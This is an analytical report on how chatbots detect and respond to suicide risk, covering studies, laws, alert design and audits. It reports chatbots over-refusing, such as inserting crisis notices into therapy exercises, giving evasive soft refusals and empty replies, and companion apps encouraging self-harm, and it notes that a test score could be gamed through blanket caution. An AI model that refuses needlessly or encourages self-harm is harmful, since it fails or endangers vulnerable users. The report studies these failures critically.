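Real conversations can go much worse than scripted ones, even at the start. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chats that included suicidal disclosures. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These users had been caught up in delusions, which often means the conversation was long and unusual, and some of the chatbots may have been older. The 99.7% figure comes from clear disclosures in the first message, so it probably overstates how often referrals appear in messier conversations.

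### Crisis notices in the middle of therapy

A crisis notice can do harm if it interrupts something that was helping. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* using prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with it to learn that they can bear the distress. A therapist who calms the patient too early can reinforce the habit of avoiding the memory.

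In one study, four models responded to 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions. In one, a client is reliving a car crash and can't stop shaking. A therapist following the treatment would ask for a distress rating and let the client continue. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead told the client to notice their feet on the floor, and to contact emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe.

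Three AI judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis resources into an exercise where they didn't belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of these, Qwen 3.5 for 83, gpt-oss-20b for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as an ongoing emergency. For example, it told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

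These are fairly clearly false alarms, because the simulated client was in treatment and the danger was in the past. But an ordinary chatbot often can't tell whether someone describing an assault is doing an exercise or needs help right now. A notice might be a reasonable mistake for a general product, but it would be much harder to excuse in one sold as therapy.

The second part of the study is less convincing. The models had to help clients question an unhelpful thought, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy. In 29 of the exercises, the researchers added a statement of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. Judges then found safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%. Suhas and colleagues treat this as interference, but Sonnet completed nearly all the exercises and typically checked on the client's safety at the end. A good therapist whose client had just mentioned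 self-harm would probably do the same, and Goel and colleagues' protocol calls for it.

The result for gpt-oss-20b looks more like a real failure. It completed 71% of exercises, down from 92%, and some of its replies stopped mid-sentence or were empty. This withdrawal would be easy to miss because the replies contained no explicit refusal or mention of a hotline.

Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people rate as helpful and harmless. That may be right, but they didn't compare any model before and after this training. They also report that the same models did well in both kinds of therapy, which doesn't fit their figures. Gemini inserted the most crisis resources during exposure and none in the other exercises, while Sonnet did nearly the reverse.

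The ratings are also not very reliable. The three judges agreed only weakly on whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate (agreement was 0.27 after correcting for chance). One judge's scores averaged 0.52 and another's averaged 0.90. Only six of the scenarios involved imminent risk, and the paper reports two scores for Sonnet on those six, 0.72 and 0.33. No human clinicians rated the replies.

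### How refusals feel to users

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal.

Some refusals were false alarms. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor, and he began to wonder what the company would do with what he had written.

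Users distinguished between hard refusals, where the chatbot openly declines, and soft refusals, where it steers the conversation elsewhere. One woman found soft refusals gentler at first but came to prefer hard ones, because she could at least tell that something she had written had triggered the system. Soft refusals made her less sure which parts of a reply to trust. A developer who replaced every hard refusal with a soft one might therefore get fewer complaints without making the chatbot more helpful.

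Whether a referral helps also depends on what the user can reach. The same woman avoided 988 because she feared losing her privacy and getting a police visit. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing."

The professionals mostly defended referrals. They thought chatbots were too unpredictable to handle a crisis, though one admitted that a bare crisis number can make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them." On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated the example refusals 4.07 on average and the users rated them 3.64. Both averages are close to the midpoint of 4, even though most of the examples came from news stories and online complaints, where bad experiences are overrepresented. The interviews show how a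 refusal can hurt someone but don't measure how often this happens.

A larger survey suggests that referrals may be least suitable for the people at greatest risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already in treatment. They used AI mainly because they didn't want to burden other people, so a message telling them to find a therapist or talk to a friend would often be unhelpful. The more severe their problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis.

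People don't always prefer what keeps them safe. Someone who intends to die may object to escalation because it would stop them. But an operator can't assume that someone in real danger will welcome a referral. The participants ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests a modest improvement. A chatbot that explained plainly what it could and couldn't do might lose less of their trust than one that switched to a script.

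Better wording may also help. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that refusals based on psychological principles scored higher on several measures of quality. It warns that such refusals can still worsen distress or give false reassurance, and that a sympathetic tone can make a chatbot seem more competent than it is.

### Do the laws cause over-refusal?

Critics could argue that mandates make over-refusal worse, because a company that fears a lawsuit may find a standard referral easier to defend in court than a thoughtful reply that turned out badly. Tang and colleagues raise the possibility that California's SB 243 could encourage standardized replies written with legal compliance in mind, but they present this as a question for research and have no data on it.

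The timing suggests that the laws were not the original cause of these refusals. Tang and colleagues ran their survey in August 2025, before either New York's or California's law took effect, and participants already described refusals and generic referrals. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, two of the three models that refused most in Goel and colleagues' tests, came out in 2024. The refusal direction also came from ordinary harmful requests unrelated to suicide. This suggests some refusals are a side effect of teaching models to turn down dangerous requests in general.

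Nepal and colleagues' results fit several explanations. The chatbots nearly always referred users to help in the first reply, then differed from one another in later replies. We would expect this if companies were doing only what the laws require. But companies might instead have trained their chatbots for common safety tests, which also focus on whether a chatbot recognizes risk and directs the user to help. Chinese models showed the same pattern. They are unlikely to have been designed around California's law, though China's rules on companion services also call for replies that encourage users to seek help.

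The laws mainly target companion apps, where the problem seems to be too little caution. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) held 960 conversations with chatbots through their public interfaces in mid-2026, simulating suicidal users, half of whom had a plan. An AI judge found an average of 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation in the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, compared with 5.0 in general chatbots. When the user had a plan, the companion apps more often glorified suicide, gave harmful instructions or moved the user closer to acting.

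The New York and California laws were already in force by then, so there is little sign that they had made these apps withdraw too readily. But most of the researchers work for a Singapore government agency, and their simulated users were Singaporean. The apps might have behaved differently toward an American user if their operators apply the required protocols only in the United States.

A future law could directly require a chatbot to withdraw. The April 2026 version of California's AB 1988 would require a pause for human review if a user kept talking about suicide. How long the user was cut off from the conversation would depend on how soon a moderator was free.

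The evidence suggests that most refusals are more likely to come from safety training than from the laws now in force. The laws could still discourage companies from fixing these refusals, because a company meets its duty to notify whether the chatbot gives only a referral or includes one in a good conversation. No published study seems to have compared the same companion app before and after a law took effect, or in places with and without such a law.

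## Designing a trigger that allows for error and for people's reactions

Most of a filter's alarms will still be false, because suicidal crises are rare among users and the operator can't change that. The operator can choose what happens between the alarm and the action, what users know beforehand, and who gets the message.

### Checking an alarm twice

Suppose a filter performs as Verily's did on its own test messages (sensitivity 0.990, specificity 0.992) and judges 100,000 users once each. At OpenAI's estimated base rate, 150 of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A human reviewer then reads every flagged conversation, confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. (The reviewer's figures are invented.)

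| Stage | Users who show signs | Users who don't | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter flags them | 149 | 799 | 16% |
| The reviewer confirms the flag | 134 | 80 | 63% |

The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of a true alarm by nine. Overall sensitivity falls to 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.89, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses 15 users who showed signs. A second, equally accurate reviewer would raise PPV to 94% but lower sensitivity to 0.80.

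The first reviewer prevents about 48 false alarms for each true alarm they dismiss. By the threshold formula, the review is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 48 times as bad as a false alarm. Failing to show a crisis-line notice to someone who needs it is probably much more than 48 times as bad as showing a needless one, so the operator should display the notice immediately. For a police visit, the ratio could easily be below 48, and the review would then be worth the extra misses.

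The 63% figure depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the filter's. But a short story that wrongly triggers the filter may also mislead a person who reads the same paragraph. If the reviewer confirmed half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, PPV would be 25%. A second check therefore works best when it uses different evidence, such as earlier messages or the user's answer to a direct question. Asking the user takes no staff time and shows the conversation to nobody else, but a user who fears the consequences can say no.

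Human review also takes time. OpenAI tries to review possible alerts to a user's chosen contact in under an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). That could be too slow for someone who already has pills in hand, so the chatbot still has to respond well during the review. At ChatGPT's scale, reviewing every flag from such a filter would require the thousands of staff estimated earlier.

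Human review also intrudes on people's privacy. About five in six of the people whose conversations the reviewer reads have shown no sign of planning or intent. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, nobody calls their family, but a stranger has still read what they wrote. The review also creates a record that someone at the company saw the messages and decided not to act, which is much like what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege. A company worried about such records might tell its reviewers to confirm anything doubtful, and PPV would fall back toward 16%.

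### Matching the action to the certainty

An operator doesn't have to choose a single threshold. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that suicide models should estimate each person's probability of harm instead of sorting people into low and high risk. With one cutoff, two patients with almost the same risk can get very different care because they fall on opposite sides of it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel would also let the threshold vary with circumstances. For example, a doctor might require a higher risk before admitting a patient with a lot of support at home.

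An operator who has a probability can set a different threshold for each action. The table compares the harm of an unneeded action with the benefit of a needed one. The values are invented, and each row has its own scale.

| Action | Harm if needless | Good if needed | Lowest risk at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line notice | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A reviewer reads the conversation | 1 | 50 | 2% |
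| Alert to a contact | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Police visit | 3 | 1 | 75% |

In the earlier example, a flag from the filter means a 16% chance that the user is showing signs of planning or intent. That is enough for a notice and a review, but not for an alert. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the chance rises to 63%, which is enough to alert a contact but not to send the police. These figures are averages, and a user who has named a method and a time would be well above them, so the operator should let a case like that skip the lower steps.

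This only works if the probabilities are accurate. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that suicide prediction researchers have almost entirely ignored calibration, meaning whether people with an estimated risk of 5% really have the outcome about 5% of the time. They point to OxSATS, a calculator that Fazel helped to develop from Swedish records of more than 37,000 people who went to hospital after self-harm. It uses 11 facts about a patient to estimate the chance of suicide within a year, and its estimates were reasonably well calibrated in a separate test. A chatbot operator seldom learns who has attempted suicide, so it couldn't easily calibrate its scores against attempts, but it could calibrate them against clinicians' labels in the same way.

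A graded system is also harder to explain than a single rule. Users who know only that the company may alert someone could assume that it reports any dark remark directly to the police.

### Telling users in advance

Operators have reason to tell users which disclosures trigger which actions, because many users fear a harsher response than they would get. The therapy clients described earlier expected involuntary hospitalization even for mild suicidal thoughts. If an operator explains that mentioning a passing suicidal thought only brings up a hotline number, some people who would have kept quiet may speak. Users also tend to find out about alerts eventually. A man who learns of the policy when his mother phones him after getting an alert may never confide in the chatbot again, and he may warn his friends.

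However, people can also learn from the explanation what to leave out. Someone who intends to die and reads that mentioning a plan triggers an alert can disclose suicidal thoughts but omit the plan.

Both effects could happen at once. Suppose 600 of 1,000 at-risk users disclose their thoughts before the operator explains its policy. The explanation reassures 100 of the 400 who had kept quiet, but 60 of the 600 stop disclosing because they have just learned about the alerts. Disclosures rise to 640, but if the 60 are twice as likely to attempt suicide as the 100, the operator now hears from fewer of the people who will make an attempt. Nobody seems to have tested this on a chatbot, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

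How much the operator explains probably matters a lot. The operator can tell users which actions are possible, who would learn what, and roughly how serious a situation has to be, without listing the words or scores that lead to a flag. A frightened person needs this general explanation, while the list would mostly help people evade the filter. California's SB 243 leaves the choice to operators. It requires them to publish "details" of their crisis protocol on their websites but doesn't specify which details, and few users are likely to read such a page before they need it.

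An operator can also warn the user when the trigger fires. If a user has named a trusted contact, ChatGPT's warning encourages them to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation. The user can still take everything back, but if they write to their friend themselves, the friend hears about the danger in the user's own words, which is probably better than any alert.

Advance notice may be worth some lost detections even if the argument about trust is wrong. People who confide in a chatbot have a strong interest in knowing who else might learn what they said, and most people a filter flags are not in the danger it is meant to detect.

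### Letting users choose the contact

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026. An adult can name one other adult as their contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. If reviewers confirm a serious concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a link to advice on how to talk about it. The message includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the message "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing."

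Letting users choose the contact helps mainly because they can leave out a violent spouse or a parent who doesn't know they are gay, so a correct alert is less likely to make things worse. The contact has also agreed to the role and is less likely to panic. A false alarm then leads to an awkward conversation between two people who trust each other.

The disadvantage is that users have to find out about the feature and set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that she, an editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't get one either. When she asked about the feature in voice mode, where it doesn't yet work, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts,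 but by then the person is already in distress.

Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People in the support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside's organization had asked for a similar feature that they could set up while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be the least willing to name anyone.

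A hypothetical example with 1,000 at-risk users and the two-stage check's 89% sensitivity shows how much the sign-up method could matter.

| Design | At-risk users with a contact | Share of them who disclose | Alerts about at-risk users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users find the setting themselves | 50 | 60% | 27 |
| Everyone gets the offer at sign-up and can decline | 400 | 60% | 214 |
| Everyone must name a contact | 1,000 | 30% | 267 |

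Compulsion, which is roughly China's approach, produces the most alerts here, even though 300 users, half of those who would have disclosed, now keep quiet. But those users also lose whatever support the chatbot gave them, and some of the alerts go to contacts the user would never have chosen freely. An offer at sign-up produces about four-fifths as many alerts without either problem. The number of alerts depends on how many people accept, and would be 53 if only 100 did.

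OpenAI has not shared adoption figures for this feature or for its parental controls, though OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) calls families' use of the controls "encouraging."

### Why clinics don't count detections

Doctors who consider screening their patients face many of the same choices. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression. But in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), the panel concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk.

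The main problem was that the panel lacked evidence that screening helped the people it identified. Accuracy was less of a problem, since most of the questionnaires in the three accuracy studies the panel reviewed had sensitivity and specificity above 0.80 for suicidal thoughts at one cutoff or another. Screening helps only if the people it identifies then get effective care, and if the benefit outweighs the harm to everyone it flags by mistake. The USPSTF lists unnecessary referrals, labeling, anxiety and stigma among the possible harms.

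For depression, the panel had 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Eight of them measured depression about six months later, and the odds of being depressed were 40% lower in the screened groups. Most of the programs also included extra care, so the screening alone may have done little. For suicide risk, the panel found one screening trial, of 443 patients who had already screened positive for depression. It lasted two weeks, and only one participant attempted suicide, so it couldn't have shown whether screening prevents attempts.

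A much larger trial tested responses to detection in 18,882 adults whose answers to a question about thoughts of death or self-harm suggested a raised risk of suicide. Some received usual care, some an offer of care management, and some a brief online course in coping skills. Care management made no clear difference to suicide attempts (the rate was 1.07 times that in usual care, with a range of 0.84 to 1.37). The rate in the online group was 1.29 times that in usual care (1.02 to 1.64), so the course may have done harm.

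An evaluation that counted detections would have given all three groups the same score, because the questionnaire had identified everyone in them. The online course was fairly close to what a chatbot could offer: cheap, automated and easy to give to thousands of people. The harm may be due to chance, because the lower end of the range is close to 1, but there is no sign of a benefit.

This also weakens the argument that a PPV below 1% can be good enough. In their estimate for follow-up calls, Ross and colleagues assumed that the calls reduce attempts by 17%, slightly more than the largest reduction in the range for care management. The two programs differ, so the calls may still work, but if they don't, no PPV would justify them.

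There is less evidence on young people. USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) found only one adequate study of the accuracy of screening adolescents for suicide risk. Sensitivity was about 0.9, but specificity was 0.60, so the test would flag 400 of every 1,000 adolescents who weren't at risk. The panel again made no recommendation on suicide risk, though it does recommend depression screening from age 12 to 18. It calculated that one depression questionnaire would produce 58 false positives and 8 misses per 1,000 adolescents if 3% of them were depressed. About 27% of positive results would then be correct. The panel accepts this because a positive result leads to further questions and effective treatments exist.

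Even that reasoning is open to challenge, because the USPSTF found no study that compared screened with unscreened young people and had to infer the benefit from the accuracy of the tests and the success of treatment. A later review, *Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care*, also found no such studies and warned that accuracy alone doesn't justify screening. For example, adolescents identified by a questionnaire might be less ill than those in treatment trials and benefit less from treatment.

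Other experts already recommend suicide-risk screening. According to *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, the American Academy of Pediatrics calls for it every year from age 12. There is a good argument for this, since the USPSTF itself reports that 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care provider in the previous year. The disagreement is mostly about whether to screen when missing someone at risk could be fatal but nobody has shown that screening helps.

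None of this justifies a chatbot ignoring someone who says he wants to die, because saying so is a recognized sign of risk. The USPSTF's statements concern patients with no such signs, so they apply more directly to software that scans everyone's messages for hints of suicide risk or asks every user about suicide.

### Scores that decide who gets help

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) goes further than the USPSTF. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE tells clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE says they should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

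NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* gives two reasons for a similar policy. Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and four in five of the mental health patients who die by suicide were rated "low" or "no" risk at their last contact. The second reason doesn't show that the ratings are uninformative. If 95% of patients got those ratings, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the suicides, making them nearly five times as likely to die by suicide. The ratings could therefore be informative and still be a terrible way to decide who gets no help.

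Some advocates of the policy overstate how often suicide risk tools are wrong. A circular to British training bodies, *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), reports that the tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore "wrong over 95% of the time." That error rate applies only to the people a tool flags. The tool is usually right about the much larger number it doesn't flag, because few of them die by suicide.

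Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE drew firm conclusions from a review of very little evidence. But they share some ground with NICE, because they accept that a model is useful only if it leads to effective care. They wrote in 2024 that they knew of no study that had measured how any suicide model affects patients once clinicians use it.

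NICE's alternative is hard to copy on a chatbot. Its guideline covers people who have harmed themselves, a small group at high risk, so a hospital can aim to give each of them a full assessment. An operator with hundreds of millions of users needs some way of choosing which conversations a person should read. It can still follow NICE's principle that no one should miss out on help because of a low score. For instance, it could make crisis resources easy to find for every user and have the chatbot ask about safety whenever a message is unclear, whatever the filter's score.

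### What California will count

A law could require operators to show that their triggers work. California's yearly count of referral notices can't show this, because an accurate trigger and an inaccurate one can produce the same count. For example, two operators could each report 10,000 notices when one had sent 8,000 of them to people with suicidal thoughts and missed another 2,000 who had them, while the other had sent only 1,000 to such people and missed 9,000.

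The drafts of SB 243 would have required more. According to a California Legislature analysis, the March 2025 version would have made operators report each year how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up. It would also have required regular third-party audits. The analysis suggested requiring the auditor to be independent, and noted that the bill didn't tell the department receiving the counts what to do with them. By July, according to *SB 243* (2025), legislators had made the audits independent, required a public summary, and redirected the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention.

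TechNet and other trade groups objected that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI models without reducing risk much. The state's own costs would have been minor, since the health department expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff. The final law dropped the audits and both counts, and replaced the count of detections with the count of notices.

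The dropped count of detections wouldn't have separated true from false alarms either, because it would have included people wrongly flagged for ideation, such as the novelist. Comparing that count with the number of notices could have shown how often an operator detected something and sent nothing. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been more useful, because it covers a separate danger that the current report leaves out. The audits would have checked compliance with the bill, which set no limit on errors, so an auditor could have approved a detector that was nearly always wrong. TechNet's objection is therefore somewhat persuasive against those audits, but much less so against an audit that measured errors.

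The final law also states that the yearly report "shall include only the information listed." An operator that wanted to share its false-alarm figures with the state would have to publish them elsewhere.

### Testing a chatbot with VERA-MH

A test with simulated users can measure some of what the referral count leaves out. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a free automated test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. One AI model plays a user and talks to a chatbot. Another model, the judge, rates whether the chatbot detected possible suicide risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

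*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared the judge's ratings with those of clinicians on the 90 simulated conversations mentioned earlier. With GPT-4o as the judge, chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.77). Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 as judges. Each of the four models judged the conversations five times and gave nearly the same ratings each time.

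The judges were less reliable at catching the worst behavior. When most clinicians thought a chatbot's behavior had high potential for harm, the judges agreed only 77% to 85% of the time. The clinicians' majority view is also an imperfect standard, because when two clinicians disagreed, one most often gave the best rating and the other the worst.

VERA-MH also penalizes false alarms lightly. If a chatbot sees suicide risk where there is none, the worst rating it can get is "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm," and the judge then skips the other four ratings. This light penalty is reasonable if the chatbot only adds a hotline number. But the test can't distinguish between a chatbot that adds a number and one that abandons the conversation, so a developer could improve its score by making the chatbot more cautious with everyone.

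The test used just ten user profiles, none of them under 18, and only about one in seven clinician ratings indicated no suicide risk. It therefore can't show how many false alarms a chatbot would raise among ordinary users. The simulated users' openness about their thoughts matched the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings, which matters because veiled disclosures are the hardest to detect. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, and the researchers also hold equity in its parent company. The researchers have since revised the test and warn against using it as a comprehensive certification.

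### What an audit would have to measure

An auditor could estimate an operator's real PPV by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations, mixed with unflagged ones so that the clinicians don't know which were flagged. This part of the audit is easy because flagged conversations are few and the operator already has them. The auditor would need to calculate PPV separately for notices, alerts to contacts and police reports, and state what each was meant to detect.

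Finding misses is much harder. In the two-stage example, the filter misses only 1 or 2 of the 150 users who show signs, and they are among about 99,000 users it didn't flag. An auditor would have to read roughly 66,000 unflagged conversations to find one. If the auditor read 3,000 and found none, there could still be about 99 misses, in which case the filter might catch only 60% of cases.

An auditor can find more misses by reading mostly conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Stamatis and colleagues did something similar when they had clinicians read conversations that only one or two of a model's four runs had flagged. The auditor would still need a random sample of the rest, because a filter might give a very low score to a message in code. Strangers would then be reading the conversations of people whom nobody suspected of anything. An operator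 could reduce this intrusion on privacy by removing names or asking for volunteers, though volunteers may write differently from other users.

An audit should also follow what happens after an alert. It could record how many users opened the crisis line's page, whether the contact reached the user, whether the user thought the alert was right, and whether anyone ended up in a hospital or a police station. But these records can't show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts, because the people who get alerts were already at higher risk. To test that, Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend randomized trials, ideally assigning whole groups, such as clinics, to use a model or not.

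Most of the USPSTF's depression trials suggest a way to test whether alerts help. They screened everyone but gave the results only to the clinicians in one group, so any later difference between the groups came from acting on the results. An operator could run its detector on all users but send alerts for only half of them. Withholding an alert about somebody in obvious danger would be wrong, but assigning alerts at random is easier to defend in borderline cases, where nobody knows whether an alert does more good than harm. The trial would have to be huge, since even a trial of 18,882 people at raised risk left the effect of care management uncertain. The operator would also need users' consent to find out who later attempted suicide.

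Finally, an auditor would have to check whether people disclose less after the trigger changes. The operator's own counts aren't enough, because a drop could mean that users feel better, are disclosing less or are using different words. The auditor could anonymously ask users whether they had had suicidal thoughts and whether they had held back from telling the chatbot. If the operator introduced the change in some places before others, the auditor could compare answers between those places. The auditor should also break down the results by age and other groups, because totals can hide a drop in one group, as when HIV testing fell among gay men in some states while the total number of tests rose.
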